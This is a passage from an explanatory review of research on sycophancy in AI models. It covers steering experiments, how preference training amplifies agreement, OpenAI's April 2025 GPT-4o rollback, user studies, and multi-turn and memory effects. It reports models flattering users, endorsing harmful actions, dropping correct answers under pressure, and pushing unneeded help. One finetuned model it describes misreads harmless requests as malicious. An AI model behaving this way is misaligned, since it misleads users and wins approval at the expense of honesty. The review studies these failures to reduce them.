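A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. The researchers tried values from −4 to 4.

When steering strengthened the assumptions in the "more" rows of the table, replies became more indirect and, except for three probes, more validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less accepting of the user's framing. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wants an objective view made replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct.

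Many of the reported correlations between steering strength and sycophancy are close to 1. These are rank correlations over a handful of steering strengths, so they show that the ratings moved steadily in one direction but don't measure how far they moved. Steering single assumptions had less consistent effects than steering groups of them. Strengthening "the user is right" raised validation with some probes and lowered it with others.

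For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on the sycophancy ratings and steered with those. This also changed sycophancy, but it reduced a general measure of reply quality by more than 50% in the worst case, compared with about 10% for steering with assumptions. They take this as a sign that assumptions are a step toward sycophantic replies. They may be right, but an intervention can reduce quality less without acting on the cause of sycophancy.

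Steering had much less effect on factual sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. Changing most of the assumptions had no significant effect on how often this happened, and strengthening the assumption that the user wants objectivity made it happen more often. The effects were also small on Cancer-Myth, a set of patients' questions that contain false beliefs about cancer. One explanation the researchers offer is that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge that the model lacks.

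The assistant needs no extra information to get the grant example right, since the transcript includes the word "submitted". But the pasta reply gets a fact about the user wrong, and these results give little reason to expect steering to correct that error.

### What the reports and probes can show

Cheng and colleagues caution that steering along a probe's direction doesn't establish that the model has a single internal state that is the assumption. Some other factor could cause both the assumption and the reply, or the direction could reflect wording that tends to accompany the assumption. They also leave open whether a model's verbal report accurately describes what happens inside it.

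One of their own checks supports this caution. If a direction encodes an assumption, steering along it should also change what the model reports about the user. Steering had the expected effect for only 17 of 27 probes in the 70-billion-parameter model and 15 of 36 in the smaller one. Choi and colleagues also found, in the decoding work described earlier, that a model's answer about its user can differ from the assumptions behind its replies.

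When models had to state their assumptions about the user before replying, their replies were sometimes more sycophantic. A researcher who asks an assistant whether the user is busy should therefore ask in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question can't influence the reply.

### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues also propose a reason why models assume that people want reassurance. Models learn from conversations between people, and people may want different things from an AI than from each other. To test the second part of this, the researchers showed crowdworkers a set of questions and asked what kind of support each one called for. The options were information, esteem support (such as reassurance) and emotional support (such as empathy). The table gives the share of answers that chose esteem or emotional support:

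| Questions | Human conversation | Asking an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worded to invite reassurance, such as "This headache is probably nothing, right?" | 94% | 58% |
| Posts from r/AmITheAsshole | 68% | 54% |

The researchers call this difference the expectation gap. The gap disappeared for questions that plainly asked for information. About 80% of answers in both conditions classed those questions as informational.

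Part of the gap may come from how the questions were worded. In the human condition, participants judged what the asker was "primarily seeking", whereas in the AI condition they imagined asking an AI and said what they would "primarily expect". Someone could want comfort from a chatbot without expecting to get any. A follow-up on 90 messages partly addressed this problem by asking annotators what the writer wanted in both cases, describing the text as either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again saw more demand for information and practical help when the recipient was an AI.

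Even with an AI, though, more than half of the answers in each row were for some form of reassurance or empathy. An assistant that assumed people wanted this would be right more often than not on these questions. The models' average score for validation-seeking was above 0.72, but the researchers note that this score can't be directly compared with a percentage of people.

The other part of the explanation, that models carry over the norms of human conversation, remains untested. Testing it would require models with different training, since preference training could produce the same assumptions by rewarding agreeable replies. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compared conversations between people with conversations between people and AI, and found that the AI reproduced surface features of human dialogue without the social logic that connects them. For example, people adjusted how strongly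 they used moral language as a conversation developed, while the AI's moral language stayed at the same level whatever the user wrote. If models do carry over human norms, they seem to copy the wording more than the way people adjust it during a conversation.

This distinction fits the grant example quite well. Between colleagues, "so you can get back to it" is a polite way of showing you remember what the other person is doing. A person would normally stop saying it once they heard the work was finished. An assistant could have learned the courtesy but not when to drop it, though neither study looked at such remarks.

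### Changing what a model has read about users

A model may also start a conversation with expectations about users in general. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) call these expectations a social prior and test the effect of changing them. They used 1,625 realistic scenarios of AI use to generate four matched collections of articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents. The collections differed only in the main motive they gave AI users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate personal goals or just getting a task done. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each collection.

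The training changed how the models interpreted the same messages. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair, since they had already done a lot for him that year. The original model's most likely explanation was that the user felt unappreciated and wanted balance. The copy trained on exploitative users described the user as using the repair for "emotional leverage". Across 300 requests for advice, words related to manipulation or deception appeared in 36% of that copy's descriptions and at most 8% of any other model's.

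Kumar and colleagues then tested whether these assumptions led to sycophancy, using ELEPHANT's three measures, each rated from 1 to 5. The copy trained on exploitative users scored lowest on all three, even though in the structured version it rated users as seeking more validation and less objectivity. If assuming that a user wants validation simply caused sycophancy, this copy should have been the most sycophantic.

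The link between assuming that a user wanted validation and giving it also differed between the models:

| Model | Correlation between assumption and validating reply |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Trained on users who help others | 0.15 |
| Trained on users with legitimate personal goals | 0.34 |
| Trained on users who want a task done | 0.35 |
| Trained on users who exploit others | −0.02 |

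An assumption about what a user wants doesn't determine how the model will respond. A model could assume that someone wants validation but withhold it because it also assumes the person is manipulative. In the copy trained on exploitative users, the assumption that the user was right predicted validation better ($r = 0.35$).

This doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, whose steering experiments used models without such training. The training on exploitative users also had broad side effects, including higher scores on tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, so that copy's replies may have been less validating because it had become less kind in general. The results from the two ways of asking also didn't fully match. In the open-ended version, the same copy mentioned validation or reassurance for 17% of messages, more than the other fine-tuned copies but less than the original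 model's 27%.

A second experiment tested whether evidence about a particular user could correct these expectations. Kumar and colleagues wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 300 tasks and had the models judge the user's intent. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed negative intent to 78% of the harmless requests and 99% of the ambiguous ones. No other model exceeded 2% for the harmless requests or 23% for the ambiguous ones.

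The researchers then put five earlier requests from the same user before each task, with either helpful or exploitative purposes. In the other three fine-tuned copies, an exploitative history made a negative judgement of the ambiguous requests 26 to 29 percentage points more likely than a helpful history did. In the copy trained on exploitative users, the difference was zero. Its judgements were already so negative that an exploitative history could hardly make them worse, but a helpful history didn't improve them, even though there was room to. A strong enough expectation about users in general can therefore outweigh evidence about a particular user.

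Something similar could happen with finished tasks. Training conversations probably contain far more users who are in the middle of something than users who have just finished, so a model could learn to expect that people still need help, and might keep expecting it even after a user says "all done". Kumar and colleagues found that a small amount of text can shift a model's expectations about users. When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text, the model agreed with the documents' description of AI users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. But they did not study whether models expect users to be in the middle of a task, and documents deliberately written about one motive are much more uniform than ordinary training text.

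### Accepting or questioning what a partner says

People in a conversation usually accept what others tell them, but they also check it against what they already know and try to resolve any conflict they notice. Researchers use the term "epistemic vigilance" for this checking. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier work by Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky on accommodation and epistemic vigilance found that models treat the user as a reliable source by default, and that they were less sycophantic when prompted to rely less on this assumption.

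Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Undermines Epistemic Vigilance in Cooperative Vision-Language Tasks*, tested vigilance with a game of spot the difference. Two models each see an image the other can't see, and have to work out by talking whether the images are identical. The models often overlooked evidence in their own image and agreed with their partner when they shouldn't have. Sarkar and colleagues call this over-accommodation, using the term to mean agreeing too readily with a partner, which differs from the sense used so far.

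Steering could also reduce these errors. The steering direction came from examples of sycophancy unrelated to the game, which suggests that flattery and overlooking one's own evidence have something in common inside the model. This gives some support to the idea that different failures to respond properly to a partner share a cause.

But it isn't clear that the same steering would help with the grant example. In the game, the model trusts its partner too much, whereas the assistant in the pasta reply defers to the user too little. One of the nine assumptions above was that the user knows more about the situation than the model, and weakening it is one way to reduce sycophancy. But that assumption is correct when the question is whether the user has submitted an application, so the assistant should act on it.

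Models can also overestimate how much two speakers have in common. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) had vision-language models judge how well two people understood each other in dialogues about maps. Access to the maps improved the models' judgements overall but also made them more likely to overestimate agreement. Seeing more of the dialogue helped the models about half as much when they had both maps as when they had none. A detailed record of the task may therefore lead a model to rely less on what the speakers say. Six turns of grant drafts could similarly affect how an assistant interprets "all done", although a transcript is very different from a map.

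Sometimes an assistant's instructions explicitly tell it what to assume about the user. In a small informal experiment, models were given descriptions of the user that the conversation then contradicted. For example, the instructions called the user a young child, but the user asked about pensions and investments. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its written reasoning that it was talking to an adult, but still explained finance in terms suitable for a child. It adapted more readily when the description was wrong about the user's expertise rather than their age. Only seven scenarios with this model ran to completion, and it may have kept to the description because it was obeying its instructions. The result is still a useful example of a model that recognises a fact about the user but doesn't act on it. In the grant conversation, nothing instructs the assistant to treat the user as busy, so obedience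 couldn't explain the same behaviour there.

### "Still busy and in need of help" as an assumption

In the pasta reply, the assistant seems to assume that the user is still busy and needs help. Like "wants validation", this assumption concerns the user's situation or wishes and can influence a reply without appearing in it. None of these studies tested it. The nine dimensions don't cover time pressure or unfinished work, and the closest are the wish for guidance and the wish for practical help. Cheng and colleagues found that strengthening these two made replies less validating, so an assistant steered this way might flatter less but offer more unneeded help.

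FIGS, the benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the error. One of its ten rules requires a model to acknowledge what the user has shared and keep it up to date in later replies, and another forbids inventing, exaggerating or dismissing the user's experience. In conversations designed to test how models respond to users' feelings and choices, eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on average broke the first rule in 5% of cases and the second in 2%.

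When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to prioritise accuracy, sycophancy fell in all eight, but violations of these two rules rose to 20% and 15%. A fix for flattery can therefore make models worse at representing the user's situation, although some of the violations were cold or dismissive replies, a different fault from inventing a busy evening. But a prompt asking for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy by about half or more on the four models they tested it on, without increasing failures of this kind.

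Cheng and colleagues' structured method could test the grant example directly with one added statement, "The user has little time this evening". Researchers could have the model score it in three versions of the conversation and collect the replies separately:

| Version | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The dinner question alone | A general expectation that users are busy |
| "Submitted it an hour ago, all done" and the dinner question | An assumption that people who have just finished something are still busy |
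| The full conversation, if the other two scores are low | Stale context from the drafting turns |

If all three scores were low and the replies still sent the user back to the application, it would be more likely that the phrase is a habit of wording or that the model's report is inaccurate. A probe could help distinguish these explanations, but it would need a different design from the one Cheng and colleagues used. Their probes average activity over the whole prompt, so in the full conversation the average would mostly reflect six turns of grant writing and give very little weight to "all done".

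## How preference training rewards agreement and further help

An assistant may reply as if the user wants reassurance or more help because training rewarded such replies. Preference training turns people's choices between replies into a score, then makes high-scoring replies more likely. Raters' slight preference for agreeable replies can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. Researchers have tested this for agreement, but the idea that it also happens with unneeded help still rests mostly on analogy.

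### From choices to a score

Developers usually turn raters' picks into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ in conversation $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two replies' rewards. A gap of 0 means raters are evenly split, and a gap of 1 means 73% of them prefer the first reply. If raters choose, 55% of the time, a reply that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user, the fitted gap is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.2.

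Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what reinforcement learning then does with such a gap. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the classic version of preference training.) In theory, training ends with a model that reweights its original replies by their reward:

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{k\, r(x,y)}$$

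Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $k$ is the optimisation pressure, the inverse of $\beta$ in the DPO formula given earlier. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies earn one reward, all correcting replies earn another, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{k\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap. Suppose that a user says something false and the model agrees 30% of the time before preference training. The table shows how often it would agree afterwards:

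| Raters who choose the agreeing reply | $k = 1$ | $k = 5$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Developers often run DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, which corresponds to $k = 10$, although real training only approximates this theoretical end point. In the middle row, a small majority of raters favouring agreement turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. In the top row, the same process makes the model more honest. The problem originates in the raters' preference, because optimisation magnifies whichever preference they have.

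The effect also depends on how often the model agrees to begin with. In the 55% case with $k = 10$, a model that starts out agreeing with the false statement only 1% of the time would end up agreeing 7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely unaffected.

Preference training may not increase agreement even when raters usually prefer it, because the average reward gap depends on the log-odds of each comparison, and a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. For example, suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet the average gap is −0.02, slightly in favour of correction. Under strong optimisation, the exponential weighting of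 rewards gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring replies, so a few very appealing flattering replies can increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in data Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of replies, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from those features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

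No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, and truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen. The 55% in the table above is therefore a realistic size for the preference. But real reward models respond to many features at once. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the preference model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

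Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies earned a higher average on the rest.

They then tested the prediction about optimisation with best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N replies and a reward model picks the best one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is expected when replies are selected by score, but it confirms that the gap measured on one model's replies predicts how another model's behaviour will change. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the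 version before it.

Why raters prefer agreement is less clear. They may choose what seems kinder, or they may share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because someone with a misconception is likely to rate a correction poorly. They have not tested this, but the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product do collect ratings from the person who wrote the message.

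### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it gave more detail three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

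OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update combined changes to how training used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

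OpenAI has not published its weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how this might happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 below an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.5 above. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the combined gap is −0.14. Changing only the weights, so that they are equal, makes the gap +0.10. If a model starts out flattering users 30% of the time, training with $k = 10$ would reduce this to about 10% with the 80% weighting and raise it to 54% with equal weights.

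OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward had trained the model to win.

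The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Because OpenAI withdrew the whole update, the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed to the sycophancy. It is good evidence that a change in rewards can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic within one update, and that users' approval can hide the problem.

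### How much people like being agreed with

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants endorse what users do and how people react. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on general requests for advice, Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, and statements describing harmful actions. The main measure was the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action.

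The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the advice questions in the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people approved in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear side. The models approved in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%, or 48 points more than people. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%.

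The figure of 49 seems to be the average of this gap and the one for the Reddit posts. Stanford University (2026) applies it to both sets of prompts together in its news article on the study. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, while the human rate is zero by design because the researchers selected posts that the community had condemned. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, but the study gives no human rate for those.

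Counting replies that take no clear side, which were the majority for both people and models, shrinks the gap to 13 percentage points. By the preprint's figures, models explicitly approved in about 25% of all their replies to the advice questions and people in 12%, so the models still approved about twice as often.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, the researchers then compared a sycophantic assistant, which told people that their behaviour in a conflict was justified, with one that told them it was not. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns. The table gives the differences between the sycophantic and the other version on 7-point scales:

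| Participants' rating | One reply | Eight-turn chat |
|---|---|---|
| How right they were | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply or replies | +0.64 and +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 and +0.96 | +0.61 |

The first two rows are differences in average ratings, and the last two are estimates from the researchers' statistical models. Sycophantic replies made people more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologise. People also rated these replies as better, so a developer who trained on such ratings would reward the more harmful replies.

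However, the study had no neutral version. The researchers instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the ratings compare approval with disapproval and don't establish that people prefer flattery to a balanced reply. Each participant also saw only one version, so the ratings are more like a thumbs-up than the paired choices used to train reward models.

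In this study's eight-turn chats, people still rated agreement more highly at the end, though by a smaller margin. Collecting ratings at the end of a conversation might therefore not be enough to remove the incentive to agree. Eight turns in one sitting is still far less than the long-term use that OpenAI said it had not fully taken into account.

### Is preference training the main source?

Raters' preferences can increase sycophancy without being its main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three benchmarks. The table gives their results for social sycophancy, measured with ELEPHANT:

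| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Nearly all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest late increases came during OLMo 3's final round of reinforcement learning, which used automatically checkable rewards instead of preferences. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that round.

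Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. In two of the three model families, supervised fine-tuning examples and preference training examples activated it about equally on average, but there were far more fine-tuning examples. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only suggestive about causes.

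*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent after pre-training but present in every version that had gone through later training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, pre-trained models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than their fine-tuned versions did. Models that have only had pre-training are hard to test in conversation, and small differences in the prompts may explain the conflict. Either way, supervised fine-tuning could account for much of what people usually attribute to preference training.

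Preference training may still contribute indirectly. OpenAI says its supervised fine-tuning examples are replies written by people or by existing models. If those models had already been preference-trained, a new model could pick up their habits by imitation. Yang and colleagues' results also come from models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with particular training recipes. The GPT-4o update suggests that a stronger or badly weighted reward can have a much larger effect.

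### Does the same pressure reward more help?

The formulas above apply to any feature of a reply, such as a closing offer ("Would you like me to turn this into a shopping list?") or the remark "so you can get back to the application". If raters choose replies with a given feature slightly more than half the time, optimisation should make that feature more common.

Researchers have measured raters' preference for agreement, the resulting reward and the effect of optimising for that reward. For further help after a task is finished, they have only weak evidence that raters prefer it. In the ProactBench comparison described earlier, raters usually chose the more proactive replies, but the test's design favoured those replies, and raters might react differently to an offer of help with something the user has already submitted.

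The *Science* study can't fill this gap. Cheng and colleagues instructed both versions of the assistant not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, and to end the conversation after eight messages from the user. The versions therefore had the same limits on offering help and differed only in whether they expressed approval.

But agreement and extra help sometimes occur together. In one example from the preprint, GPT-5 received a single sentence from someone saying that, since they didn't have to do anything, they wouldn't. GPT-5 called this a powerful realisation and then, without being asked for anything, listed ways to make doing nothing more intentional. A reward model scores the whole reply, so if raters like the approval, it may also learn to reward the list that comes with it. Preference training could therefore encourage unneeded help even if nobody wanted it, but no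 one seems to have measured how often agreement and extra help occur together.

Rating replies one at a time could also favour closing offers of further help. An offer makes a reply look attentive, and a rater who sees only that reply never has to turn it down. In a real conversation, the user has to decline or ignore the offer, possibly after every message. Ratings of whole conversations would take that effort into account. This remains a conjecture, because none of the studies above compared replies with and without a closing offer under both single-reply and whole-conversation rating.

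Companies may also favour longer conversations for reasons unrelated to ratings. OpenAI says that its A/B tests measure usage patterns, among other things. A measure that counts messages would record a success when a user answers "yes, please" to a closing offer, and also when a user writes back to complain that the task is finished. OpenAI doesn't say that it rewards models for usage during training, but if usage influences which versions a company releases, the effect can be similar over several updates.

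The companion apps described earlier, some of which ignored a goodbye, have the clearest incentive of this kind. But the experiment with scripted goodbyes examined only the apps' replies, so it can't separate the effects of training from those of instructions to keep the user talking.

### When raters miss the mistake

In the pasta example, the outcome would depend on how many raters notice that the application is finished. Suppose raters compare the original reply with one that leaves out "so you can get back to the application". Raters who notice the mistake choose the corrected reply 95% of the time, while those who miss it find the remark considerate and choose the original 60% of the time. If 10% of raters notice, the original wins 54.5% of comparisons. If 20% notice, it wins 49%. With $k = 10$ and a model that makes such remarks 30% of the time before training, training would raise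 that rate to 72% if 10% of raters notice and lower it to 22% if 20% do.

These percentages are invented, but they show why conversation length might matter. A rater who has to read six turns of grant writing before judging a dinner suggestion may skim them and miss "all done", but the user who wrote it would not. Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy about false beliefs to get worse when users rate replies to their own messages. For finished tasks, ratings from users could help, because they know best whether the task is over. The two faults might therefore need different raters, even if the same training process amplifies both.

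Researchers could test much of this without training a new model. Following Shapira and colleagues' method, they could generate 64 dinner suggestions that mention returning to the application and 64 that don't. They could then score them with public reward models in two versions of the conversation, one in which the user is still drafting the application and one in which the user has submitted it. A good reward model might give the remark a good score while the user is drafting but should penalise it after the user has submitted. If a reward model rewarded the remark in both versions, preference training would push the assistant towards the mistake.

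A second test could use the models that Yang and colleagues studied, since their developers have released a version from each stage of training. Counting closing offers and references to finished tasks in each version would show when these habits appear. If most of the offers and references were already present after supervised fine-tuning, the example replies would be a more likely source than the raters.

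## What long conversations and saved memory add

Training gives an assistant its general habits, but each reply also depends on the conversation so far and any saved memory. This material could make the assistant more agreeable, or it could supply a fact that is no longer true, such as "the user is preparing a grant application". Most studies of long conversations measure agreement, but the grant mistake involves an outdated fact.

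### Agreement after two weeks of chatting

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations to test whether context makes assistants more agreeable, in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens.

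The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's whole conversation, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a language model had extracted from the conversation.

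| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points, so a memory profile would take Gemini from 30% to about 75%. However, the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. The effect isn't inevitable, since GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of context.

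Some of the increase also had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations from another dataset, sycophancy rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Llama's figures are less reliable because it produced gibberish with many of the long contexts, which the researchers had to exclude. Six turns about a grant application might therefore make a model slightly more agreeable whatever they contain, although they are much shorter than the contexts in this study.

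In a second test, more relevant to outdated facts, the researchers asked two of the models to explain a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as taxes or immigration. The students then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average. But the more accurately a model could infer a student's politics from the conversation, the closer its explanations came to that student's views, by 0.12 to 0.20 points on a four-point scale for each step in accuracy. Information from old turns can therefore influence the answer to a question that doesn't mention it, as in the grant example, though the effect here was small.

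### Pressure over several turns

Other studies look at what happens when the user keeps disagreeing. SYCON Bench (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) measures the first turn at which the model abandons its original position, called Turn of Flip, and how many times it changes position, called Number of Flip. A model that gives in at the second objection and keeps its new answer has a Turn of Flip of 2 and a Number of Flip of 1. If it instead returns to its first answer at the third objection and gives in again at the fourth, the Turn of Flip is still 2 but the Number of Flip is 3.

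Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, applied this approach to medicine. Ten models answered 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 questions about biomedical research, and a simulated user then objected four times. The first objection only expressed confusion, and the last questioned whether an AI could be trusted at all. The researchers' main measure, Resistance, is the share of cases in which the model has not yet changed its answer after turn $t$. The average Turn of Flip follows from it:

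$$\text{average Turn of Flip} = 1 + R(1) + R(2) + R(3) + R(4)$$

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its diagnosis in 44.1%, 25.6%, 19.1% and 16.1% of cases after the four objections, which gives an average of 2.05. The four percentages also show that most of the decline came from the first and mildest objection.

After all four objections, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its diagnosis in 94.2% of cases and GPT-5 in 83.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 4.7%. On the research questions, which are answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", no model kept its answer more than 50% of the time. GPT-5 gave up 88.4% of its correct answers there and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that models stick to wrong answers more firmly than correct ones. Part of the difference may arise because models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, and it would often have been wrong.

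These tests count every change of answer as a failure, but in the grant conversation the assistant should change its answer. If the user responds to the pasta suggestion with "I told you, I've submitted it", a model that gives in easily will correct itself straight away. Kim and colleagues suggest training models toward "Yes, but..." replies, which acknowledge the objection and keep the original position. A model trained this way could reply, "Yes, you've submitted it, but your budget table still needs a total".

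Personal information can also affect how firmly a model holds its ground. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles covering traits such as age, education and personality. With a profile, the models comforted users more and hedged more. The effect on their judgement depended on the role they were playing:

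- When giving personal advice, they questioned the user's framing more often than they did without a profile.
- When judging conflicts from Reddit, they assigned blame about as often as before.
- In debates, they became more open to the user's position.

In ten-round debates with one model, Qwen3 235B, the model abandoned its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the user's supposed personal experience than when they were generic. The personal rebuttals also contained different arguments, so the personal information may not fully explain the difference.

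Kelley and Riedl's result for Reddit conflicts differs from that of Jain and colleagues, who found large increases in agreement on similar posts. Jain and colleagues' memory prompt asked for personalisation, while Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models how to use the profiles. This supports the view that the instruction caused much of the increase, although the two studies also used different models and profiles. A product that tells its model to use saved memories might therefore encourage both flattery and needless references to an old project.

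### Getting lost when details arrive gradually

Long conversations can also make models less accurate without any pressure from the user. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split complete instructions into small pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. In one maths problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then in later messages adds the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

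Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the complete instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so dividing the instruction did little harm by itself. The models also lost little ability, since their best results over ten attempts at each task fell by only about 16%, but the gap between their best and worst results more than doubled.

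Laban and colleagues attribute the problem partly to models' tendency to give a full answer before they have all the details. The models fill the gaps with assumptions, then build on that answer when the real details arrive. They also give too little weight to turns in the middle of the conversation. Warning the models that details would arrive gradually improved results by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier details in every message helped more, but the models still did worse than when they received everything in a single instruction.

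Newer models do somewhat better. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users are part of the problem, since they never correct a model's wrong assumptions. Rewriting their messages to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that models can close most of the gap by learning from the answers they give when the instructions are complete.

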